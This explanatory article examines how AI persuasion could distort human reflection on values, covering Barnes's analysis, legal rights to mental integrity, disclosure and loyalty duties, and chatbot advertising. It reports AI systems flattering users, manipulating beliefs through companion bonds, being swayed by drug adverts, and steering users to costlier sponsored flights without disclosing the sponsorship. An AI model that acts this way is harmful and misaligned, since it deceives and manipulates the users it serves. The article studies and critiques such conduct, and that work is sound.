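# Protecting human reflection on values from AI manipulation and persuasion

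## Value reflection and how AI persuasion could distort it

Value reflection is thinking through what one ought to care about, alone or with others, in a way that can change one's values. People do this when they reconsider a religion or a political loyalty, and societies do it through public argument and lawmaking. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, fear that AI will distort this reflection, even when it works exactly as its makers intended. A system that talks with millions of people can shift what they value, either because its owner wants that or as a side effect of how its developers trained it.

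### Reflection by a person and by a society

Someone who has always eaten meat may begin to wonder what she owes to animals. She reads about how farms keep hens, argues with her brother, and goes without meat for a month to find out how much she minds. She may become a vegetarian, or she may decide that her old view was right. Either way, her conclusion depends on the reasons she considered and the experiences she had, and she can reopen the question later.

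Now suppose she does much of this thinking with a chatbot from a company that takes money from a meat producer. The chatbot can mention some studies and leave out others, or encourage one doubt and ignore another. Even if everything it said were true, she would finish the month with a view that someone else had picked for her, and it would feel like her own. The same would happen if the company's staff wanted everyone to become vegan.

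Many people have changed their minds in a similar way, most of them recently. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Long Reflection* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, that the public recognised the plight of animals only after twentieth-century industry had severely harmed them. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why such cases depend so heavily on reflection. Mistreated groups of people won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can do none of this, though humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Future digital minds might not complain either if their designers build them not to.

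A society faces a similar task when it decides what to do with new wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI could make the people making these decisions millions of times richer than anyone is now. People with very different outlooks currently agree on a good deal because health and money serve almost any goal, but they will agree on less once everybody has plenty of both. Those who think pleasure is what matters will want to spend the surplus on a different kind of life from those who care about fulfilling people's own wishes. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. By the essay's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

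Such a society would have to debate the question, and it could easily get the answer wrong the first time. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill therefore recommends that laws on questions nobody is yet wise enough to settle should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, and the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose founders began with interim agreements and replaced them nine years later. MacAskill wants to avoid lock-in, a state in which nobody can revise values or institutions, even if they are mistaken.

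Ord and MacAskill have also proposed reflection on a much larger scale, which they call the "long reflection". Their motive is that people have often been confident in moral views that were wrong. Aristotle defended slavery, and Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, point out that Kant favoured universal democracy while holding that women had no place in civil society. Under the proposal, humanity would first bring the risk of its own destruction close to zero, then put off irreversible projects, such as settling the stars, until it had worked out what is of value. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists suggested lengths from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. In an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined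 ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compared this to the time a person ought to spend thinking before choosing a career. He would have AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgement to humans, at least for a long time. The EA Forum entry also records an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that removing nearly all risk would itself require large irreversible decisions, on global government for example, which the long reflection was meant to inform. MacAskill now treats the idea as one option among several. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he looks more generally for a state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future, and one of his conditions is public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

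### Persuasion and manipulation

That condition fails if arguments win because a machine is good at pressing them. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. A doctor who explains honestly why a patient should stop smoking is persuading, and so is a swindler. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. Philosophers and lawmakers disagree about its exact definition. For example, some would call the chatbot's omission of inconvenient studies manipulation, while others would call it ordinary advocacy.

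Banning all persuasion would not help reflection, because people need other people to think well. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) encountered this problem in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* while working on a hopeful plan. He separates deliberation, in which people figure out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. He suggests that if everyone had a trustworthy AI to compete for them, humans could deliberate at their own pace, and the outcome would not depend on who was winning the competition.

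Christiano expects persuasion to cause problems for the plan. Two people who talk while they deliberate learn from each other, but each also has a motive to distort the truth or play on the other's fears. They could deliberate separately, or agree early on to rule out certain kinds of manipulation, but Christiano sees drawbacks to both. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these problems for years, replied that hardly anyone was working on how to define manipulation or enforce such agreements.

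### Why aligned AI does not remove the problem

An AI is aligned, in the usual narrow sense, when it does what its user or maker intends. Even if engineers fully achieve this, a political party can instruct its AI to win over a voter, and the AI will try, because it is aligned with the party rather than the voter. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) came to think that the larger danger might be a world that has solved alignment in this narrow sense while people still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection.

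The voter's own AI may not protect him. Developers can train assistants on users' ratings, and users like to hear that they are right. Barnes expected that on a contested subject, the best-rated answer would give strong arguments for the user's present view and a weak version of the opposing one, so the assistant would learn to give more answers like it. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. It requires no ill will, and it distorts reflection by stopping it. The woman with doubts about meat would hear increasingly well-written versions of what she already half believed.

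People might prefer AI advisers that don't question their values. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out but seldom whether it is mistaken. Forethought thinks many people will treat superintelligent advisers the same way. It also raises the possibility that some ideas are so potent that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them, and that holding them then makes the person less likely to change their mind again.

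In the exchange under Christiano's essay, he and Dai each guessed, without a model, how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose through bad deliberation. Dai's guess was well over half. He had in mind people who fall for bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Christiano estimated a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He attributed most of the avoidable loss to the power to lock in a poor view, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. Their estimates differ because they disagreed about whether people who have gone wrong eventually recover. Dai pointed to friends and institutions that he had watched reason worse over a few years, and suggested that competition may have kept earlier societies' thinking sound. Christiano saw little evidence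 that such decline becomes permanent. Even with his lower estimate, he considered the problem comparable in importance to alignment, with far less work going into it.

### Barnes's analysis of AI persuasion

Barnes wrote the most detailed early account of how AI persuasion could shape a society's values, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She began with reasons for doubt. Only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. The propaganda studies she looked at mostly found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, though often from only minutes of television a week. Evolution also gives some reason for scepticism, because ancestors who let strangers talk them into anything would have fared badly.

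In all of these cases, she argues, the persuader gets very little of each person's time. A spouse or close friend probably has far more influence than an advertisement, but no campaign can supply every voter with a charismatic friend. Persuasion is limited mainly by personal interaction time, and AI removes that limit. A companion or tutor that talks with someone every day for months could change that person's opinions a great deal without being any more skilful than a persuasive human. Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people in much shorter conversations.

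Persuasion is also easy to train. A developer can pay people to chat with a system and then ask them what they believe. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats, each with a score. This score is a belief-change objective, a training target that rewards an AI for how far it moves people's beliefs or values. Training an AI to explain things correctly costs more, because the developer needs experts to check the explanations. The beliefs people report just after a chat may not last or affect what they do, though follow-up surveys would correct some of that. Since a conversation takes minutes or hours, a system can learn to steer one without being able to plan over months. Barnes therefore thought strong persuasion might arrive before AI capable of running a company.

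A commenter under the essay added that the difference in difficulty is greatest in philosophy, where a developer can easily ask people whether an argument convinced them but has almost no agreed way to check whether the argument is correct.

Barnes then extended the argument from individuals to whole ideologies. Religions and political movements already compete, and those that urge followers to recruit others and keep their children in the movement tend to grow. This process has been limited because ideas pass imperfectly from one person to the next and because their truth has some effect on whether they survive. Highly persuasive AI would let a movement transmit its doctrine more faithfully and keep more of its members, so truth would matter less and the movements best at spreading would grow regardless of their merits.

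People who saw this happening would have good reason to shield themselves and their children from other groups' AIs. Barnes noted that parents already care about their children's political ties. In 2016, about a quarter of people in the UK said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party. Each family would think it prudent to use filters and ideologically safe tutors. In the extreme case, society would break into isolated groups that cannot reason or cooperate with one another, or a state would use the same tools to make its rule permanent. Moral progress would slow in both cases because hardly anyone would meet a serious argument from outside. A person who chooses some isolation for her own reasons is in a different position.

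One reader thought this picture too exotic. The reader argued that if AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of ordinary propaganda, the dominant ideologies would spread and harden even without AI companions. The part about selection still holds under this objection, but it no longer depends on companions.

Barnes also estimated, for each of three kinds of system, the probability that $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce it at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning.

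| System | What it would achieve with about half of the people who use it | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After talking to it, and despite a warning that it may lie, they trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion bot | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
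| Assistant bot | They trust its advice over their friends' on matters they cannot check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

She called these figures very made-up. She judged the whole threat perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue power against human wishes, though she added that a quarter of such catastrophes might involve persuasion across a whole society. The estimates date from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and are forecasts of the order in which abilities would appear. Her warning about timing has held up better. She argued that once persuasive systems are common, whoever controls them can take over any effort to certify AI as truthful, so people need trustworthy assistants and filters before then.

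Proposals for protecting reflection on values include a right to form one's own beliefs and values, disclosure of whose interests an AI adviser serves, bans on training AI to change beliefs, limits that people set for themselves in advance, and deliberation without AI. Some writers want more AI in reflection. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt favors prioritizing systems that help people think and cooperate. Writers disagree about whether anyone can define manipulation well enough to forbid it, how strong AI persuasion is, what earlier media rules achieved, and whether any limit can work once persuasive AI is everywhere.

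## The case for a right to form one's own beliefs and values

One way to protect people's reflection on their values is to give each person a legal right over it, which governments, companies and other people would have a duty to respect. Supporters argue that some ways of changing a person's mind wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well, and they see no reason to treat a person's mind as less her own than her body.

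### Watson, Bublitz and Merkel, and Farahany

In *With the intent to defraud or mislead* (2021), the philosopher Lani Watson uses the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin to explain epistemic rights, which concern information, knowledge and truth. Salespeople for its maker, Purdue, falsely told American doctors that the risk of addiction was less than 1%. Purdue also sold the pill as lasting twelve hours, and withheld a study in Puerto Rico that had found about half the patients needed another dose sooner. Watson counts the falsehoods and the withholding of the study as violations of epistemic rights. She adds that Purdue failed to seek evidence it ought to have sought, and abused the trust that doctors place in a manufacturer.

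On Watson's account, people have epistemic rights because of the kind of beings they are, whether or not the rights make anyone happier. McGlynn (2023), in *Epistemic rights violations and epistemic injustice*, sets out the structure that Watson takes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Whenever one person has a claim, someone else has a matching duty to do something or refrain from it. The duty may fall on a doctor, a newspaper, a company or a state, and failing in it violates the right only if there is no good justification. Throwing a stranger's phone into a river normally violates her rights, but not if she is about to ring a hospital with a bomb hoax. Watson wants regulation and legislation as a remedy. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to criminal misbranding and were fined a total of $634 million.

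Watson's duties would cover a chatbot company that leaves out studies about hens to please a sponsor. They fit less well when a companion bot tells its user nothing false and hides nothing from her, but changes her values over several months by making her dread its disapproval.

In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel pointed out that criminal law may punish cutting someone's hair against his will but often doesn't punish deliberately causing him mental suffering. They proposed a right to mental self-determination, which everyone would hold against the state and other people. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart 2025) traces their argument to self-ownership. On this view, anyone who thinks people own their bodies has a strong reason to think they own their minds too. Someone would breach the right by severely interfering with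 another person's mind, either by undermining her control over it or by exploiting a weakness she already has. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg 2021) lists Bublitz and Merkel's examples, which include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant and an online shop that uses subliminal images. Bublitz and Merkel suggest a new criminal offence for severe cases. Their right also includes the freedom to shape one's own inner life, so it wouldn't stop a woman from asking an AI to help her care more about animals.

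Bublitz and Merkel call conversation an indirect intervention because it reaches the mind through the senses, whereas a drug or an electrode acts directly on the brain. People can usually question what they hear, so under this distinction a chatbot looks less threatening than a brain implant. Ligthart doubts that the distinction should decide what the right covers. The European Court of Human Rights already accepts that defamation, which consists of words and pictures, can damage a person's psychological integrity.

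Nita Farahany, a legal scholar who writes about brain technology, uses the term cognitive liberty for a person's self-determination over her own brain and mental experiences. Everyone would hold this right, and reading or altering someone's mind without her consent could breach it. Farahany wants human rights bodies to recognise it by updating existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. The duty would fall first on governments, which would have to pass laws to bind companies. But she defines "thought" narrowly. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, records her view that a thought is a product of thinking with rich or substantive content, unlike an emotion, an inclination or a preference. On this definition, an AI that argued someone out of her belief that hens suffer would alter a thought,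 while one that dulled her sympathy for them might not. Other people Shaheed consulted said that emotions are part of thought, because they make a person more likely to think one thing than another. Their argument is stronger for values, because people often discover what they value by noticing what upsets them.

### Freedom of thought in human rights law

Much of this right is already written into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976. Article 18 guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19 guarantees freedom of opinion and expression. Lawyers separate the inner part of these freedoms, having a thought or an opinion, from the outer part, such as preaching or publishing. Governments may restrict the outer part by law where necessary, for instance to protect public safety or other people's rights. Lawyers call the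 inner part absolute because governments may never interfere with it, even in a national emergency.

The strictness reflects a belief among the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Covenant's forerunner, that much depended on a free mind. René Cassin of France called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". A vote or a free press is of little use to someone whose government has already decided what she will think. Shaheed says the freedom has up to four parts. Nobody may force a person to reveal her thoughts, punish her for them or impermissibly alter them, and the state may also have to maintain conditions in which people can think freely. The ban on impermissible alteration matters most for AI persuasion, but the Covenant doesn't define "impermissible" or even "thought".

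Courts have done little to fill the gap, although more than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought. With one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, has decided such cases under other rights. In two of them it found a breach of free expression and thought it unnecessary to rule on freedom of thought. Shaheed says the European Court also avoids the question, and cites *Riera Blume v Spain*. In that case police had taken members of a supposed sect to a hotel, where their families held them for ten days while others tried to "deprogram" them. The court ruled in 1999 that the detention was unlawful, but did not rule on freedom of thought. Judges also long doubted that anyone could reach thoughts directly. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) quotes a US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1942 that even the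 most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals differ greatly in what they would require of an AI provider. Ligthart wants courts to read existing treaties as protecting people from any significant interference with their minds that they haven't consented to. Human rights generally bind states, so a government that used a chatbot to change citizens' views would have to justify doing so, but a private provider would have no new duties until a legislature acted. In *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, Keese and Leiser (2025) offer a test for when online manipulation violates freedom of thought, based on how hidden, prolonged and frequent the influence is, how vulnerable its target is, and how important the affected thoughts are. A provider that violated this freedom could not defend itself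 by citing a good purpose, because the right is absolute.

*The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) proposes legislation aimed at companies that would limit cognitive manipulation, particularly in education, employment, health and politics, and prohibit experiments on people's thinking without their consent. Providers of AI assistants and companions would owe loyalty to the user, and people harmed by their products could obtain a remedy.

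The most detailed list of proposals is in *The Right to Friction* (Valente, 2026), which one person drafted with AI assistance and submitted to the EU's consultation platform. Valente argues that companies keep users engaged by removing friction, his term for disagreement and challenge. He thinks this wears down people's capacity to deliberate, too gradually to be visible in any single conversation. Most of his seven proposals would work through the EU's AI Act.

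| Proposal | What a provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Affective transparency | Disclose how emotionally responsive it has made the system, and how it profits from engagement |
| Cognitive autonomy metrics | Report estimates of lost deliberation, users' capacity for human relationships, and how often they ask for challenge |
| High-risk status for companion and therapy bots | Pass an assessment before sale, document the system, arrange human oversight and monitor it afterwards |
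| Logging of requests for challenge | Count these requests, if possible on the user's own device and without keeping the conversation |
| Friction on demand | Show in tests that the system can argue back or withhold approval when the user wants it to |
| Disclosure of friction rights | Tell users when they sign up, and at intervals afterwards, that they can ask for challenge, and how |
| A general right to friction | Give accurate information about friction, grant requests for it, and not erode users' deliberation without consent or disclosure |

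Valente's list of duties is more convincing than his mathematics. He measures the harm as a "deliberation deficit":

Δ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ max(0, F_th − F(s)) · A(s) ds

Here F(s) is the friction that the system supplies at time s, F_th is the least friction the user needs to think for herself, and A(s) is her level of autonomy. The formula adds up every shortfall, so it includes small losses that accumulate over years. But it also multiplies each shortfall by autonomy, so a less autonomous user builds up a smaller deficit given the same threshold and treatment, although Valente expects disadvantaged users' deficits to grow fastest. He also gives no unit that a regulator could use to measure friction.

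In Valente's second model, a user's appetite for validation, V, and the AI's supply of it, R, increase each other: dV/dt = αVR − βV and dR/dt = γV − δR. Valente reports that when α equals β the system passes through a Hopf bifurcation, a change in which a steady state gives way to cycles. These equations have no such bifurcation. If the constants are positive, there is a tipping point at V = βδ/(αγ) and R = β/α. Both quantities die away from low enough starting values and grow without limit from high enough ones. Raising γ, which sets how readily the AI responds with validation, lowers the tipping point for V, so Valente's practical worry still holds despite the mistake.

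The duty to argue back on request needs none of this, and engineers could test now whether a system meets it. But a user who enjoys flattery is unlikely to ask. A system that argues back also has to choose which objections to raise, which gives its maker another way to steer the user.

### Which kinds of influence the right forbids

A ban on ever altering another person's thoughts would make it illegal to teach or to change a friend's mind in an argument. The lawyer Malcolm Evans warned in 1997 that a broad and absolute freedom of thought might outlaw advertising, and the Covenant's drafters agreed that the right should not protect against ordinary persuasion. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) adds a harder case. Psychiatrists sometimes medicate delusional patients against their will, partly to change what they believe, and an absolute ban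 would rule this out even where the treatment helps the patient think freely again.

The right must therefore be a right against certain kinds of influence. Several scholars propose two layers of protection. A broad right to mental integrity would cover many kinds of interference, though governments could justify some of them, such as nudging people towards vaccination. Freedom of thought would absolutely ban a few of the worst kinds. Ligthart (2025), in *Enslaving Minds*, suggests that this ban should cover exploiting people's mental weaknesses so seriously that it resembles the domination that makes slavery wrong. Few chatbots would reach that threshold, so most disputes about AI persuasion would fall under the broad right, where a court can weigh the provider's reasons.

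Critics object that "significant interference" is too vague for a court to apply. Supporters answer that privacy and bodily integrity were also vague until judges made them more precise case by case. The European Court still says that "private life" has no exhaustive definition, yet it has held that taking a cheek swab without consent interferes with it, even though the swab is quick and usually painless. Judges have also begun to define improper influence. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), a case about religious conversion, the European Court distinguished discussing one's beliefs with others, which is proper, from brainwashing and from putting improper pressure on people in distress or need. That distinction would apply naturally to a companion bot that promotes an ideology to someone who has just lost her husband.

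A broad right need not prohibit every interference with what it protects. German constitutional law protects even feeding pigeons in the park as part of the free development of one's personality, but the state may still restrict it for good reason. People also consent to a great deal of influence. Anyone who opens a newspaper accepts that it may change her mind. But this consent covers only influence she is generally aware of. Someone who opens a chatbot to discuss meat agrees to that conversation, but not to an undisclosed sponsor directing it.

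The comparison with the body answers the objection that the right is too vague, but it gives less reason to expect that courts would apply the right well. A person knows when someone has put a swab in her mouth, so the judge can start from an event both sides accept. With influence, the parties would disagree about whether anything happened beyond an ordinary exchange of reasons, and the provider would hold most of the records. Cheong points to a further obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment restrains only the government and AI companies might use it to challenge laws meant to restrain them.

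### When the person endorses the change

Judges can refine a right only if somebody brings them cases, and people injured in this way may not want to complain. Suppose the chatbot's maker did steer the woman back to eating meat, and she finds out a year later. She may well say she is glad, because she would be judging the company by values it gave her.

In principle, someone may have a claim against interference with their mind even when it benefits them. Douglas and Forsberg imagine a barista who secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee. He feels better for a few hours, but they think she has wronged him, either more seriously or in a different way than if she had given him an asthma drug that eased his breathing. Bublitz likewise counts improvements imposed without consent as breaches of mental integrity. If this is right, the wrong occurs at the moment of interference,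 and a good result doesn't cancel it.

The barista example supports less than it seems to. The barista uses a drug, and Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument would breach mental integrity, even without consent. The customer also keeps his old values, so he can object by his own standards once the drug wears off, whereas the woman's standards have themselves changed. She could waive her claim, since in Hohfeld's scheme a right-holder can release others from their duties, but a waiver is worth little if the company's influence made her willing to give it.

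Someone other than the manipulated person could act. Doctors had no reason to complain about Purdue's salespeople while they still believed them, and the prosecution was based on what the company had done. The criminal offence that Bublitz and Merkel want would work the same way. Cheong proposes review boards for AI, modelled on the committees that approve university research on human subjects, which could step in before any user changed her mind. But manipulation of values would be harder to prove than the case against Purdue. Prosecutors could show that the 1% figure was false, but no study can show that a value is false, so they would need evidence of conduct, such as a sponsor's payment or an instruction to play on users' fears.

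Claims on another person's behalf also carry a danger, as *Riera Blume* illustrates. The families in that case believed their relatives' convictions weren't really their own, and held the relatives in a hotel to reverse those convictions. A government with the power to declare that citizens' sincere values came from manipulation could treat dissidents the same way. It would be safer to let regulators punish or restrain the persuader but give them no power over what the persuaded person now believes. She would be entitled to learn what the company had done, and could then decide for herself whether to reconsider.

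## The case for disclosing whose interests an AI adviser serves

Supporters of disclosure want users to know whose interests an AI adviser serves before the conversation starts, so that they can decide how far to trust it. Disclosure would restrict companies less than a ban would, because a provider could still promote a view as long as it did so openly.

### Three things a provider could disclose

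A provider could tell users that they are talking to an AI, who pays for or directs its answers, and what its developer trained it to achieve. Lawmakers have focused mostly on the first disclosure, which Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires. That disclosure would do little to help a woman with doubts about eating meat who knows she is using a chatbot but not that a meat producer pays the company behind it. Even a chatbot without a sponsor may flatter her if its developer trained it on users' ratings, so she would also want to know about its training.

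She needs this information more because she is asking about values. A traveller who takes a chatbot's advice on flights can compare prices the next day, and after a few bad tips he will stop using it, whoever was paying. Nothing that happens later will show the woman that she got bad advice about hens. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden points out that people who have deliberated badly about ethics may not agree afterwards that they went wrong. If the woman can't judge an adviser by results, she has to judge it partly by who made it and why. A sponsor's argument can still be sound, but if she knew about the sponsor, she would know which omissions to look for.

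People who don't know whose interests an AI adviser serves may judge it by whether it seems to understand them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then spend two hours judging how well an AI could identify, imitate and explain their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. An accurate picture of a user's values is as useful to a sponsor as to the user, and the researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding to mislead.

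Disclosing how a model was trained is the hardest of these to do well. Finnveden suggests that developers describe their methods clearly enough for outsiders to check where a bias could have entered. Publishing all the training data would give away something valuable, and nobody could read it all. A developer that trains a model to follow a short written constitution can publish the constitution instead, but outsiders would need some reason to believe that the company had followed it. To provide one, Finnveden proposes outside auditors and good whistleblower policies. A government with its own AI developers could repeat key experiments or even whole training runs. Most users could do none of this and would have to rely on people or institutions they trust.

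### Finnveden's ideas for legislation

Finnveden published his list in January 2024 and updated it in May 2025. He is unsure what a law against bad persuasion should look like, and starts with the narrow case of content that an AI produces in real time and a political campaign pays for, such as a chatbot that canvasses voters. The law could require the chatbot to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same positions with every voter. He thinks it would plausibly be good if this made engaging campaign bots hard to build.

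The consistency rule would help more than the citation rule on questions of values. No source can establish that farmers' incomes matter more than hens' suffering, but a regulator could pose as a farmer and then as a vegetarian, and check whether the bot told each that the candidate was on their side. A campaign could still comply with the rule by stressing different true things to different people.

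Finnveden also suggests making it harder, or illegal, for one organisation to pay another to change what its chatbot says. This would cover the meat producer in the example, unless it bought the chatbot company outright. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the possibility that a model might slant a political answer towards a party that had paid a fee or towards its owners' bias. A ban on payments wouldn't address the owners' influence, but a duty to disclose the chatbot's instructions could. Finnveden would also extend advertising law to "ad-bots" and require companies to say when people are dealing with a bot, as California already does in some cases.

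His most useful suggestion may be to test such rules before adopting them. Researchers would ask an AI to persuade people of false claims, once without restrictions and once under a proposed rule, and measure how many people it misled each time. They would also measure how much less helpful the rule made the AI to honest users. A citation requirement would be worth having if it blocked many falsehoods and made the AI only slightly less helpful.

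These experiments need claims that researchers know to be false, so they can't directly test persuasion about values. Finnveden is optimistic that methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers will also help on questions without them. That is plausible for a rule against misleading statistics, but it is less plausible that such methods would help against a companion bot that relies on its user's fear of disapproval and tells her nothing false.

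### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure leaves an adviser free to work against the person it advises. A duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put a client's interests before one's own, would forbid that. Lawyers, trustees and other fiduciaries already owe this duty to the people who depend on them. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, a 2016 article by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, proposed extending a version of it to online companies. Balkin argued that users depend on these companies much as patients depend on doctors, because they hand over private information and can't see what happens to it. He concluded that the companies should not be free to win people's trust and then use it against them. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's, and they could still sell advertising.

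The proposal is appealing partly because it might survive a First Amendment challenge, which many American laws about speech might not. States can already punish a lawyer for using a client's secrets against the client, even if the lawyer does it by talking. Balkin thought the same reasoning could cover companies in a similar position of trust.

Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020), arguing that designers should build assistants that are loyal to their users and open about any conflict of interest. Radsch's proposed legislation would make such loyalty compulsory. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026), Goutbeek asks the EU for a weaker requirement, a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive settings. He also proposes restrictions on advertising in products that people use for emotional support, and independent ratings modelled on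 European car-safety tests. A duty of care targets harmful design and so would require proof of harm, whereas a duty of loyalty would require proof only that the provider had served a sponsor at the user's expense, which is easier to show when the only injury is a change in what the user values.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and argued that a firm that depends on targeted advertising can't put its users first without giving up its business. They also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest firms. Balkin replied that a statute could give users' interests priority, since companies must obey the law even when it costs their shareholders money.

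His reply addresses the legal conflict better than the commercial one. According to Goutbeek, advertising brought in 99% of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue in 2024. A judge applying a duty of loyalty to such a company would have to decide which of its profitable practices betrayed users, and might be reluctant to condemn nearly all of them.

Value reflection adds a difficulty that Balkin's critics did not focus on. A lawyer's client usually knows what he wants, so the lawyer knows what loyalty requires, but the woman is still working out what she wants. An assistant loyal to her present preferences might defend her meat-eating, while one loyal to the person she would become after more thought would need a theory of what she would then believe. A court could still enforce the simpler part of the duty by holding that the assistant may not serve the meat producer.

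### Advertising in chatbots since January 2026

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test adverts on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go tier. The test began in the United States on 9 February, and by 11 August the adverts had reached countries including the UK, Brazil and Japan. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, a paper from May on sponsored recommendations, revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks of the pilot's start. The marketing firm SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found adverts on 25 to 30% of commercial queries (Kitson, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, 2026).

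OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts she has interacted with. The chosen advert appears below the answer and is labelled. Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises much more easily than others.

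| What OpenAI says | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|
| It labels adverts and keeps them apart from answers | Anyone can see this on the screen |
| It shows no adverts near health, mental health or politics during the test | Researchers can try such topics from test accounts |
| Adverts do not influence answers | Researchers can compare free and paid accounts, but a difference might come from the model or the user's history |
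| Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks | An auditor would need access to OpenAI's systems |
| It does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | An auditor would need records of training and product decisions |

Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their published policies. Google allows adverts above, below and, in some markets, within the AI-written summaries in its search results. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts they see elsewhere, while Anthropic says its assistant Claude will stay free of adverts. The paper identifies no publicly documented service that auctions places inside the text of an answer.

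Policies can also change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March. The exclusion of politics, which does the most to protect reflection on values, is also a company policy that OpenAI could revise.

Outsiders have begun to audit ChatGPT's adverts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study that used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see adverts. This method shows who gets which advert, but to find out whether an advert affects the answer, researchers have to control the model's input.

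Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that a team at Mount Sinai in New York tested 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. The team gave the models each case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advert. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advert and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases the share rose from zero to 100%. The recommendations usually remained medically reasonable, which made the influence hard to notice. In a subset of written answers, the models mentioned the advert only 29.9% of the time.

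The team tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking its promise about ChatGPT. If OpenAI adds the advert after the model has finished writing, the advert can't affect that answer. But OpenAI has said that users may soon be able to ask questions about an advert, and the model would presumably have to read it to reply. Users can't tell whether the model keeps reading the advert after the conversation moves on.

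Companies can also instruct a model directly. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to favour certain airlines, as a suggestion they were free to ignore, and had them advise simulated travellers. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Many also failed to disclose the sponsorship, including GPT-5.1 in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Travellers can protect themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that this short request cut sponsored recommendations to a forty-seventh of their former rate in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A table of prices and departure times makes the cheaper flight obvious, but someone asking what we owe to animals has no equivalent table to check the advice against.

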